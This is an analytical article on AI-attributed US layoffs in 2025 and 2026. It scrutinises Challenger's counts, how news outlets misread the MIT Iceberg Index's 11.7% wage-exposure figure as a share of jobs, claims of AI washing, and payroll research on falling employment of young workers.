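Challenger doesn't name the employers behind the 31,039 job cuts attributed to AI in October, but its other tables point to Amazon. Technology companies announced 33,281 cuts that month, up from 5,639 in September. Washington State, where Amazon has its headquarters, had 40,108 cuts, up from a monthly average of about 4,200 earlier in the year. Other employers with large layoffs are less likely sources. UPS's 48,000 cuts probably make up most of the 50,437 listed under "Cost-Cutting", and the cuts at Target (1,800) and Paramount Skydance (1,000) are much too small to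 explain the AI total (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October, according to ThinkAdvisor, but PYMNTS reported up to 30,000, and John Challenger spoke of "potentially 30,000 from Amazon". The tables fit the higher figure better. If Challenger's firm had counted only 14,000, other employers would have had to announce about 26,000 cuts in Washington State in the same month.

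If Challenger did count 30,000 Amazon job cuts under AI, they make up 55% of its AI total for 2025, though Amazon had announced fewer than half of them at the time. Amazon's 16,000 further cuts in January 2026 brought its two rounds to 30,000. Challenger included those 16,000 in its January count without changing its October total. It may therefore have counted 16,000 jobs twice, first under AI and then mostly under another reason.

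With 14,000 Amazon cuts instead of 30,000, the AI total for 2025 would be 38,836, or about 3.3% of all announced cuts. This is an inference from the published totals, and Challenger could confirm or correct this by listing the employers in each category. Either way, the annual figure depends so heavily on one month that it is a poor guide to how many employers were replacing staff with AI.

### Which 2025 figure is right

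Two of the figures in circulation are correct for different periods: 54,694 runs to the end of November, and 54,836 covers the whole year.

Some web pages give 54,883 instead, including Particle.news' *Report Tallies 55,000 U.S. Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025* and Allmind's *AI layoffs in 2025 crossed 50,000*. That number matches neither of Challenger's totals, and its origin is unclear. Challenger corrected its November report, but the mistake was in a comparison with 2024 and didn't involve AI. "Nearly 55,000" fairly describes all three numbers, but 54,836 is the one to use for the full year.

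The same two websites also name employers, which readers could take for the companies behind Challenger's number. Both list roughly 15,000 cuts at Microsoft, for example. Challenger can't have attributed all of those to AI, because Microsoft announced some of its 2025 layoffs before July, when Challenger had attributed only 75 cuts to AI.

### The study's figure of 100,000

Chopra and colleagues link more than 100,000 job losses in 2025 to AI restructuring but cite no source. The figure can't have come from Challenger, which had recorded only 17,375 cuts attributed to AI by the end of September, about two weeks before the date on the study. The firm's total for the whole year was only a little over 50,000.

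The figure of 100,000 job losses most likely comes from a tracker of technology layoffs run by the recruitment site TrueUp, which the team consulted in August 2025. The study's introduction cites the tracker right after a claim that AI writes more than a billion lines of code a day. That claim appears again right after the sentence about job losses, so the team may have drawn both passages from the same notes and left out the citation the second time.

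If so, the figure probably covers all technology layoffs, not just those linked to AI. By the end of August, technology companies had announced 102,239 cuts for all reasons, according to Challenger. Many of those companies were restructuring while they invested in AI, but others were correcting for earlier over-hiring or had lost customers. Without a source or a definition of "linked", the 100,000 figure isn't good evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

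### The count in 2026

AI-cited cuts rose quickly in the first half of 2026, then almost stopped, and jumped again in November.

| Period in 2026 | AI-cited cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% |
| February to April | 41,511 | 22% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 21% |

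In March 2026, AI became the month's most cited reason for job cuts, with 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Market and economic conditions remained the most cited reason for the year to date until May, when cuts attributed to AI reached 87,714, more than in all of 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). Challenger counted 214,218 cuts attributed to AI from 2023 through November 2026, two-thirds of them in 2026.

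Between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, the number of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, while their share of all announced cuts more than quadrupled, from 4.7% to 21%. The share rose faster because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall. Much of that drop came from government, where Blumenfeld reports that cuts fell by 92% after the federal reductions of early 2025. The number of AI-cited cuts is therefore a better measure of the change than their share, although a few large plans can distort both.

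Employers cited AI for 1,265 job cuts in October and for more than sixteen times as many in November. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) attributes the increase to consumer-goods makers and insurers, including Procter & Gamble and Allstate, both of which named AI as one reason for their cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, the most the industry has ever announced in a month.

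Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce probably accounts for most of the increase. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, well over half of the AI job cuts it counted that month may be at Procter & Gamble, including some that won't happen until 2030.

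## How news reports joined the study to the layoff count

News outlets first reported the Iceberg Index on its own. Within a month, CNBC had put the 11.7% figure beside Challenger's count of job cuts, and other outlets copied the pairing, often in slightly different wording. Most of these changes made the study sound more like a finding about lost jobs than it was.

### From wage value to workers

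On November 26, 2025, CNBC reported that AI "can already replace 11.7%" of the US workforce. Chopra and colleagues had measured the wage value of skills that AI tools can perform. The figure is therefore not a share of workers, and it doesn't show that an employer could replace anyone. The article, though not its headline, included the researchers' caveat that the index does not predict job losses.

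CNBC also quoted Prasanna Balaprakash, who co-leads the project, as saying the team was "effectively creating a digital twin" of the labor market. The quotation describes the planned simulation of 151 million workers, but the 11.7% came from a weighted average. Smith repeated the quotation in Fortune the next day and presented the 11.7% as a finding of the simulation.

Smith also added a claim about cost. The article opens by calling AI "advanced and cheap enough" to perform work equal to nearly 12% of US jobs, and later says the study covers jobs where AI costs no more than human labor. The study doesn't compare those costs. The mistake also appears under the heading "A key caveat", where Smith wrote that the 11.7% reflects "technical capability and economic feasibility". Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI to help with the first draft and that an editor had verified the article's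 accuracy, but it isn't clear how the cost claim got in.

If AI were cheaper than people for that much work, many employers would have had a reason to cut jobs immediately, so the cost claim made the study seem more relevant to layoffs than it is. Smith was otherwise careful, citing research from MIT's business school which found that exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023 did not lead to broad net job losses, and that companies adopting AI often grew faster.

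TechInformed, a technology news site, summarized the study briefly and accurately. It wrote that 11.7% of US wage value "is technically exposed to AI" and that the index is not a forecast of layoffs.

### The first pairing

CNBC seems to have been the first news outlet to combine the two figures, in a December 21, 2025 article about companies that had cited AI for layoffs. The websites Catenaa, Communicate Online and Telecomlive drew on CNBC's reporting. All three start with the job cuts attributed to AI, then explain that inflation and tariffs have made companies look for savings, and then bring in the MIT study. This order makes the study look like an estimate of how much companies stand to gain from cutting jobs.

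Two of the three articles state this outright. Catenaa wrote that AI can "save as much as $1.2 trillion in wages", and Telecomlive wrote that it "could save companies $1.2 trillion". The idea probably came from CNBC, since it appears in both.

Employers could save the full $1.2 trillion in exposed wages only if they turned every exposed hour into a pay cut or a dismissal and paid nothing for the AI. Suppose a bank has eight analysts who earn $100,000 each, and AI can do an eighth of each analyst's work. The exposed wage value is $100,000. If the bank keeps all eight, it still pays them $800,000, plus the cost of the software. If it dismisses one and divides the remaining work among the other seven, it saves $100,000 minus the cost of the software and of checking its output.

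Catenaa also included a dissenting expert from CNBC's article, Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute. He said many companies that did well during the pandemic had "significantly overhired". That is a reason not to take employers' explanations for layoffs at face value, and an estimate of what AI can do doesn't show whether those explanations are true.

### How a capability became a prediction

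On December 31, TechCrunch published a survey of venture capitalists, *Investors predict AI is coming for labor in 2026*. After noting workers' concerns about AI, the article says, "Evidence suggests that fear is warranted." It first cites the MIT study, which it says found that 11.7% of jobs "could already be automated", and then surveys about entry-level jobs and companies that blame AI for layoffs. Like CNBC, it links the study to layoffs, but it doesn't give Challenger's number at that point.

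A day later, the health technology site This Week Health summarized the article under a new headline, *MIT Researchers Predict 11.7% of Jobs Could Be Automated in 2026* (2026), which in full ends with "Increasing Layoffs". The investors made the predictions for 2026. The MIT researchers had written that their index does not predict job losses or when employers will adopt AI. The summary below the headline is more accurate because it says AI could already automate 11.7% of jobs, although 11.7% is not a share of jobs.

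ContentGrip's *AI layoffs are coming, say VCs* used the study to argue that the fear of job losses "isn't speculative". But it also reported a warning from Antonia Dean of Black Operator Ventures, one of the investors surveyed, that AI could become an excuse for cutting costs or hiding leaders' mistakes. If Dean is right, the number of layoffs blamed on AI could rise in 2026 without AI replacing any workers.

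### Davos and the therapists

In January 2026, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, prompted another round of articles. Bhaimiya (2026) reported in CNBC's *AI impacting labor market ‘like a tsunami’ as layoff fears mount* that AI had been "a significant contributing factor" in nearly 55,000 US layoffs. The word "tsunami" in the headline comes from Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who also expected AI to raise economic growth. Bhaimiya cited a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026.

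Bhaimiya's examples of companies that cited AI include the German airline Lufthansa. Challenger counts cuts by US employers, so the article's total probably doesn't include Lufthansa's. Salesforce is a better example. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had let 4,000 customer support workers go because AI was already doing half of the work.

Both figures appear in *Business leaders at Davos warned AI could trigger mass job losses* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted from the news site Cryptopolitan. After describing therapists whose clients are anxious about AI, the article says, "The numbers back up these fears." It cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 38% of workers worried that AI would make some or all of their job outdated. It also reports that AI "played a role" in nearly 55,000 layoffs and that, according to the MIT study,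 AI could take over "about 11%" of American jobs.

The survey only measures how many people have these fears, so it can't support them. The article's example of radiologists also weakens the case for them, because it shows that an occupation can be highly exposed to AI and still grow. Two technology executives at Davos described how radiologists use AI to do their jobs better, and noted that there are more radiologists than before, despite predictions that their numbers would fall.

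The rounding of 11.7% down to 11% in the January pairing also appears in *Personal Finance Therapists say they see more workers anxious about AI* (2026), a blog post with the same 38% and 55,000 figures. The post's title quotes a "fear of becoming obsolete", a phrase MEXC attributes to a psychologist who spoke to CNBC. Both writers probably took the numbers from a CNBC article about therapists, not from CNBC's coverage of Davos.

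The blog post also makes the strongest claim about the layoffs, that 55,000 people lost their jobs "just from AI". Challenger's count shows only that employers cited AI. MEXC's wording, that AI "played a role", is closer but still treats the employers' explanation as fact.

AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, states the inference that most of the articles only imply. It correctly describes the study's figure as a share of wage value, but gives the 55,000 cuts beside it and wrongly concludes that the figures "validate at least part" of the story of workplace disruption. A few lines later, it calls the 12% a share of tasks.

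### The same numbers as grounds for doubt

Fortune published two quite different articles within two weeks. On January 22, it wrote that many workers feared automation and that the layoffs of 2025 had "confirmed their suspicions". It put job cuts in the technology industry at 155,000. Employers across all industries attributed fewer than 55,000 cuts to AI that year, so at least 100,000 of the technology cuts had some other stated reason or none.

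*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), published on February 2, uses the MIT figure and the layoff count to introduce doubts about AI's effect on the job market. It describes the study as one of several that people have read as a sign of great disruption, then contrasts it with Yale research that found little change in the labor market so far. It also cites Oxford Economics, which pointed out that the 55,000 cuts were only 4.5% of those announced and suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as good news.

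Comparing AI-cited cuts with all announced cuts is sound, because both numbers count announced cuts. The MIT figure describes what tools could do in 2025, so a calm labor market in early 2026 does not contradict it. Rogelberg calls both this figure and a Goldman Sachs estimate of future displacement "forecasts" that do not reflect today's situation, but only the Goldman estimate is a forecast. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale group, made a better distinction in the same article, saying that a technology's ability to do something doesn't mean everyone will lose their jobs tomorrow, but also doesn't mean they will still have them in five years.

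Other writers cited a different MIT report, *State of AI in Business 2025*, which became known for the finding that 95% of companies' AI projects had brought no return. Gizmodo mentioned this finding alongside the 55,000 cuts and argued that AI might be "a useful scapegoat" for companies that had hired too many people or were suffering from tariffs. Rep. Foushee's office cited an article about the 95% finding in its congressional report on AI and jobs, which also used Challenger's data. In December, therefore, "an MIT study" could mean either the one used to argue that AI was ready to replace workers or the one used to argue that it wasn't working.

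The two MIT studies are compatible. An AI tool may be able to process a company's invoices, but if the company has never connected the tool to its accounts, it has work exposed to AI and no return from it. A lack of return also does not show that AI played no part in a layoff, because a company may dismiss people in the hope of a return that never comes.

Sources also differ on what the 95% measures. Gizmodo describes it as a share of organizations, while the headline of the Forbes article in the congressional report's references describes it as a share of pilot projects. The two shares can be very different. If 20 companies run five pilots each and 95 of the 100 fail, the five successes could be at five different companies. Then 95% of pilots have failed, but only 75% of companies have no successful pilot.

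Aditya Challapally, one of the report's contributors, was more direct about jobs. "There doesn't seem to be any layoffs," he said in Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (August 2025). The report found that AI was mainly replacing outsourced and offshore workers, although it expected a much greater risk in the longer term. Neither of the paired figures includes offshore workers. If a US bank replaces a contractor in Manila with software, the loss does not appear in Challenger's count of US job cuts, and the contractor's pay is not part of the US wages in the Iceberg Index.

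### Does one figure support the other?

The table shows what each of the two figures measures.

| | Iceberg Index | AI-cited job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 11.7% | 54,836 |
| Unit | Share of US wage value | Positions that employers plan to eliminate |
| Period | AI tools cataloged in 2025 | Announcements made during 2025 |
| Basis | A language model's matching of tools to skills | Employers' stated reasons |
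| Result if no employer used AI | Still 11.7% | Possibly above zero |

The last row is the most important. The index depends on which AI tools exist, so it would be the same even if no employer used them. Employers' announcements determine the count of job cuts attributed to AI, which could be above zero even if AI had replaced no one, because employers can cite AI that they only plan to use or want to blame.

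The index would be 11.7% whether AI took over the work of all 54,836 people whose jobs employers cut in 2025 or every one of those employers had over-hired and used AI as an excuse. It therefore can't show which explanation is closer to the truth. The job cuts can't confirm the index either, because employers would probably have announced the same cuts if the MIT team had used a stricter rule and arrived at 5%.

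### Reading 11.7% as 17.7 million jobs

An easy mistake is to read the study's 11.7% as a share of workers. The study covers 151 million workers, so that reading would give about 17.7 million people, and the 54,836 job cuts would equal 0.3% of that number.

But the exposed work is spread across far more people than that, so the 0.3% is a share of a hypothetical number of jobs. It is easy to confuse with the AI-cited cuts' share of all US layoffs in 2025, which is a real comparison and also happens to be 0.3%.

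Treating the ratio as a measure of progress leads to absurd results. Employers would need more than 300 years to cut 17.7 million jobs at the average pace of 2025, about 47 years at the pace of that October, and more than 10,000 years at the pace of December. The estimates vary so much because the announcements depend heavily on a few large companies, and none is useful as a forecast.

The ratio can also fall while AI-cited job cuts rise. If new tools doubled the index to 23.4% and those cuts rose from 54,836 to 80,000, the ratio would fall from 0.3% to about 0.2%, because the imaginary pool of replaceable jobs would have grown faster than the cuts.

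Converting the job cuts into dollars still doesn't make them comparable to the index, because a job cut removes a whole salary, while the index includes only the part tied to skills that AI tools can perform. The study's $9.4 trillion in wages comes to about $62,000 per worker, so the 54,836 positions would be worth roughly $3.4 billion a year, again about 0.3% of the $1.2 trillion. If AI tools could do a quarter of the work in those positions, only about $850 million of that pay would count toward the index. The actual share is unknown, because Challenger does not publish the occupations behind its count.

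### What the pairing does support

There is a more modest argument for putting the figures together. An employer's claim to have replaced office staff with AI would have to be false if AI tools could do none of their work. The study gives some reason to think the tools can do part of it, so the claim is at least possible.

Citing the study can help readers who think of AI mainly as a tool for programmers. They might dismiss an insurer's claim that software has taken over some of its claims processing, but the study's main argument is that AI can do office work of this kind too. Still, evidence that AI can do the work is only weak evidence that it has done so at a particular company.

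The national average, 11.7% of all US wages, also doesn't measure how much of a customer support worker's job AI tools can do. The index's underlying score for that occupation would be more relevant to judging Salesforce's explanation. A score of 60% would make Benioff's statement that AI was handling half of the work more plausible than a score of 5% would, but only the company's own records could confirm it.

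The index is also irrelevant to cuts a company makes to pay for data centers, even though the company may truthfully give AI as the reason.

### How the researchers present the figure

In the project's FAQ, Chopra and colleagues write that a score of 12% is "not 12% of jobs", that the index doesn't estimate job losses, and that economic incentives are outside its scope. These answers contradict most of the news versions, including CNBC's use of "replace", Fortune's claim about cost and a headline presenting the figure as a prediction for 2026. The FAQ doesn't cover layoff counts.

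Chopra discusses layoff counts in his essay of January 12, 2026, published four days after Challenger's year-end report. He groups them with GDP, unemployment and income per person as indicators that are useful for tracking outcomes but "structurally late". He argues that AI changes the skills used in a job while employment and wages stay the same, and that layoffs appear only afterward, if at all. If he is right, a small number of layoffs attributed to AI is not evidence against the index. He also warns that leaders will "overreact to visible disruptions" and miss quieter changes in everyday work, a warning that could also apply to much of the coverage of layoffs.

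The argument is reasonable for people whose work AI gradually takes over. But Chopra tests only three of the four indicators he names. He could also have compared the index with layoffs, since Challenger publishes job cuts by state. He also doesn't estimate how long the layoffs should lag. Without a limit on the delay, the theory would fit any number of job cuts, even zero.

Employers may also announce job cuts before AI has changed the work, because they expect it to do that work in a few years, as Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 illustrates. In its February article on the project, MIT Media Lab lists "preemptive layoffs" among the changes already visible in the labor market. If many layoffs are preemptive, the order of events is the reverse of Chopra's.

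The February article also comes close to linking the study to layoffs, as the news reports did. It describes hiring slowdowns and layoffs, adds that "what is visible is only the surface", and later gives the 11.7% as part of what lies below. An iceberg's tip and its hidden mass are the same block of ice, so the metaphor implies that layoffs and exposure are two parts of one thing, which the index doesn't show.

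### The change from "workforce" to "skills"

Chopra and colleagues also changed the study's title, replacing "Workforce Exposure" with "Skills-centered Exposure". The original report had the earlier phrase in its subtitle, and the first arXiv version, submitted on October 29, 2025, still used it, so the change came after that date. The paper does not give a reason.

The two texts are nearly identical, but the newer one often has "skills" or "tasks" where the October report has "jobs" or "work".

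| October 2025 report | Retitled paper |
|---|---|
| "Headlines focus on tech layoffs" | "Headlines focus on tech skills" |
| "when jobs shift" | "when skills and tasks shift" |
| "technology and software jobs" | "technology and software tasks" |
| "how work itself is changing" | "how skills and tasks itself is changing" |
| "direct technology jobs" | "direct technology tasks" |

The grammatical error in the fourth row suggests that somebody replaced words one at a time without rereading the sentences. The last change makes the paper less clear, because the rest of the sentence gives technology's share of employment, which consists of jobs, not tasks. Not every change makes the language milder. The abstract listed with the first arXiv version describes AI that "transforms quality control tasks" in car plants, while the retitled paper uses "automates quality control", as the October report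 did.

Chopra and colleagues stated in their October report, dated almost six weeks before CNBC's first article, that the index does not predict job losses. They kept this main caveat unchanged in the retitled paper. Journalists who treated the figure as a forecast could have checked it against the study.

But the October report also gave news reports an example of joining the study's findings to layoffs. The section that opens with the unsourced figure of 100,000 job losses ends with a highlighted box about tech layoffs. The box also describes the "hidden mass" beyond the technology sector as five times larger. The retitled paper removes the mention of layoffs from the box but keeps the figure of 100,000 job losses.

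## Whether AI caused the job cuts blamed on it

Employers cited AI for 54,836 of the job cuts they announced in 2025, but outsiders can rarely check whether it was the real reason. Several economists think companies often exaggerate AI's role. Employment data suggest that AI may also be reducing hiring, which counts of announced cuts don't include. Employers are hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do, but researchers still disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

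### AI washing

AI washing usually means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. The research firm Forrester also uses the term for companies that cut staff too early because they expect AI to make them more efficient, as Zillman reports in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (2026).

Suppose a bank dismisses 100 clerks because it expects new software to process loan applications next year. The bank is honest if it says it cut the jobs because of AI, or at least because of what it believes AI will do. But no software is doing the clerks' work yet, and if the software performs worse than expected, the bank may have to hire people again.

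Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, thinks many announcements are of this kind. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an interview in which he advised people to read past the headline to what companies actually say, which is often "We expect that AI will cover this work." He thinks companies say this because investors want to hear it.

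Cappelli also described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced but never carried out. Share prices used to rise on news of job cuts, until investors noticed that some of the cuts weren't happening. Challenger's count would include phantom layoffs.

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, sees a similar motive. In her view, a chief executive who blames AI doesn't have to tell investors that the company has struggled with tariffs, falling immigration or uncertain government policy. These motives are plausible, but they don't show that any particular company misled anyone, because a company that really had replaced people with AI would have just as much reason to tell its investors.

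### Amazon and Salesforce

Amazon has given different explanations for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that the corporate workforce would probably shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". After the first round of cuts that October, according to Zillman, Jassy blamed the company's culture and the layers of management it had added during years of rapid growth. Amazon again blamed bureaucracy for the second round in January 2026.

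Both explanations could be true, since the memo was a forecast for the coming years and Jassy's later remarks were about one round of cuts. But if Amazon does account for 30,000 of the AI-cited cuts in 2025, and Jassy's later explanation is right, the count of AI-cited cuts for that year falls to fewer than 25,000.

The cuts may also have helped pay for AI. Amazon expected its capital expenditure to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up 60% in a year, as it built data centers.

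Salesforce is a more convincing case because Marc Benioff's claim about its customer support workers, also reported by NewsNation, is about what AI does now, unlike the statements Cappelli criticizes. Salesforce could support the claim by publishing how many customer requests its software resolved without a person before and after the cuts, and how many of the support workers moved to other roles. Without such figures, the claim depends on the word of Benioff, whose company sells AI customer service software.

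### The argument from productivity

Oxford Economics used national statistics to test whether AI was replacing workers. If AI were doing the work of people who had lost their jobs, companies would produce as much as before with fewer workers, and output per worker would rise faster. In *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), the consultancy found that productivity growth generally wasn't accelerating. It concluded that firms did not appear to be replacing workers on a significant scale, but said this could change quickly if AI kept improving and many firms adopted it.

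This is a good argument against claims of mass replacement. It can't show whether AI caused the cuts that employers blamed on it, because there were too few of them. Even if software had taken over all the work of those 54,836 people, the effect across the Iceberg study's 151 million workers would have been tiny:

Rise in output per worker ≈ 54,836 ÷ 151,000,000 ≈ 0.04%

Productivity figures vary by much more than this from one quarter to the next.

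The argument also doesn't support Oxford Economics' preferred explanation, that companies hired too many people after the pandemic. A company that lays off people who had too little to do produces the same amount with fewer workers, so correcting overhiring on a large scale should also have raised productivity.

National averages can hide changes in particular industries. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has grown. These industries produce more than 40% of US GDP, and an effect of AI on office work would probably appear in them first. But the institute attributes the losses partly to overhiring and simpler ways of working, and higher productivity is consistent with those causes as well as with AI.

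Overhiring should become a weaker explanation as time passes. A company that hired too many people in 2021 had good reason to cut jobs in 2023, but by late 2026 it has had several years to correct the mistake. Chris Martin, a researcher at the job site Glassdoor, still described the cuts at profitable companies in early 2026 as partly "a hangover effect" from the tight labor market a few years earlier.

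### What the layoff count misses

The count could also be too low. Employers attributed 133,611 of the cuts they announced in 2025 to restructuring, and Challenger's tables don't show how many of those employers were reorganizing around AI. If AI was the main reason for one in ten of those cuts, the AI total would rise by about 13,400, or almost a quarter.

Jobs that employers never fill, which the count also leaves out, could make a bigger difference. Some evidence suggests that companies prefer leaving jobs unfilled to laying people off. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) cites New York Federal Reserve research in which companies adopting AI reported few direct layoffs and were much more likely to retrain their staff. Canada's central bank found that people's chances of finding work in highly exposed occupations had fallen well behind those in unexposed ones, while the rates at which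 workers left their jobs remained similar.

### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab studies whether AI is changing the kinds of jobs people have. Researchers who worked on the study write in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. They examined the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and found a broadly stable labor market.

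A standard way to measure a change in the mix of occupations is to compare each occupation's share of employment at two dates:

Change in mix = ½ × sum of |new share − old share|

If an economy has 10 clerks, 20 nurses and 70 other workers, and later has 7 clerks, 23 nurses and 70 other workers, the shares have changed by 3, 3 and 0 percentage points. Half the sum of these changes is 3, which means that 3 in every 100 workers would have to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one.

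By early 2026 the Yale researchers had found that the mix of jobs was changing, but not fast enough to signal a major disruption. Rogelberg reports that they also found no change in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Their October 14, 2026 update found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

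These results count against a large effect on the whole economy but are less informative about smaller ones. If all 54,836 people whose cuts employers attributed to AI had moved to different occupations, the occupational mix would have changed by about 0.04 percentage points. The mix also stays the same if a company replaces two junior programmers with two senior ones. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so the Yale measure of how long people stay unemployed can't classify that graduate as exposed.

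Gimbel thinks a recession could be the next real test, because it would give companies a stronger reason to adopt AI widely.

### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence that AI may be reducing employment comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly pay records for millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each by age. From late 2022 to September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 but rose by 6% to 9% among older workers.

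That difference might have nothing to do with AI. Higher interest rates, for example, may hurt software companies more than hospitals, and software companies employ many young people in exposed jobs. The team therefore adjusted for whatever affected all of a firm's workers in a given month. If a bank cut entry-level jobs by 10% among both analysts and security guards, the team would attribute that 10% to the bank's situation and count only any further drop among the analysts.

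With this adjustment, employment of the youngest workers fell by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The differences for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant. The paper's introduction gives the main result as 15 log points, a unit economists use for proportional changes, or a decline of about 14%. The 16% is probably the same gap expressed as the less exposed group's gain relative to the more exposed group.

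The team also used data on Claude usage to separate occupations in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have adjusted headcount rather than pay.

The researchers revised the study in August 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the shortfall at 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall follows from these two numbers:

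1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, such as home health care, rather than from losses in exposed ones. The 19% is not an update of the 16%, because it comes from a simple comparison that does not adjust for conditions at each firm. The same comparison gave a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has grown by four points.

The revision also found that young workers had lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This fits the Canadian evidence. It also means that, if AI is the cause, most of the effect would not have appeared in Challenger's count.

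### How the payroll and Yale results fit together

The ADP payroll researchers found no widespread job displacement, so their findings conflict less with Yale's than they appear to. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the payroll results, shows that they depend heavily on age.

| Annual employment growth since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
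|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, and the two most exposed groups of occupations made up 66%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, young workers in those two groups made up about 5% of total employment. A 19% shortfall among them would reduce overall employment by about 0.9% over three and a half years. A change that small and gradual is easy to miss in national data, although it matters a great deal to people looking for their first job.

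The sample isn't nationally representative, either. It includes 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so it leaves out new companies and those that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gaps were larger in their sample than in national surveys, especially in education, health care and public administration.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused, but they give several reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Young workers in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it, so the gap isn't only a correction of pandemic hiring.

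But the revision weakened some of the original evidence. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. In 2025 they found that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before AI tools spread, but they now say some of the differences began before then. With the improved data, estimates that adjust for each firm's hiring also depend more on the details of the method. The 16% was one of those estimates, so it is less secure than it looked in November 2025.

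Remote work is the main rival explanation to AI. According to McKinsey, New York Fed economists estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because novices are harder to train at a distance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a 2026 study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which exposure to remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because many jobs that people can do from home on a computer are also among the most exposed to AI.

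Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work. They also find that young people lose ground only where AI does the task for the user, which suggests AI is the cause because remote work doesn't obviously explain that pattern. But many of the occupations where AI automates tasks may also employ more novices who need training, so the pattern doesn't settle whether AI or remote work is responsible.

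A more direct test is whether hiring falls most at firms that use AI, and the evidence on this conflicts. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found in US résumés and job postings that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same difference between age groups in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish result is hard to explain if AI is the main cause, though workers may use AI without encouragement, and the Danish and American labor markets differ.

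### Recent graduates

Two studies from September 2026 reach different conclusions about new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. Employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points for graduates in the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

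In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no such decline in a monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. They did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

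The studies measure different things, so both could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost income but isn't unemployed. If the most exposed majors account for a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the average for all graduates by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss.

Oxford Economics instead attributed the earlier rise in graduate unemployment, which reached 5.5% in March 2025, to a weak economy and a large supply of graduates. It noted that graduate unemployment had risen most in countries with the weakest labor markets. This is a reasonable explanation for graduates as a whole, but it doesn't show why those with the majors most exposed to AI did worse than the rest.

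### The missing white-collar jobs

RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

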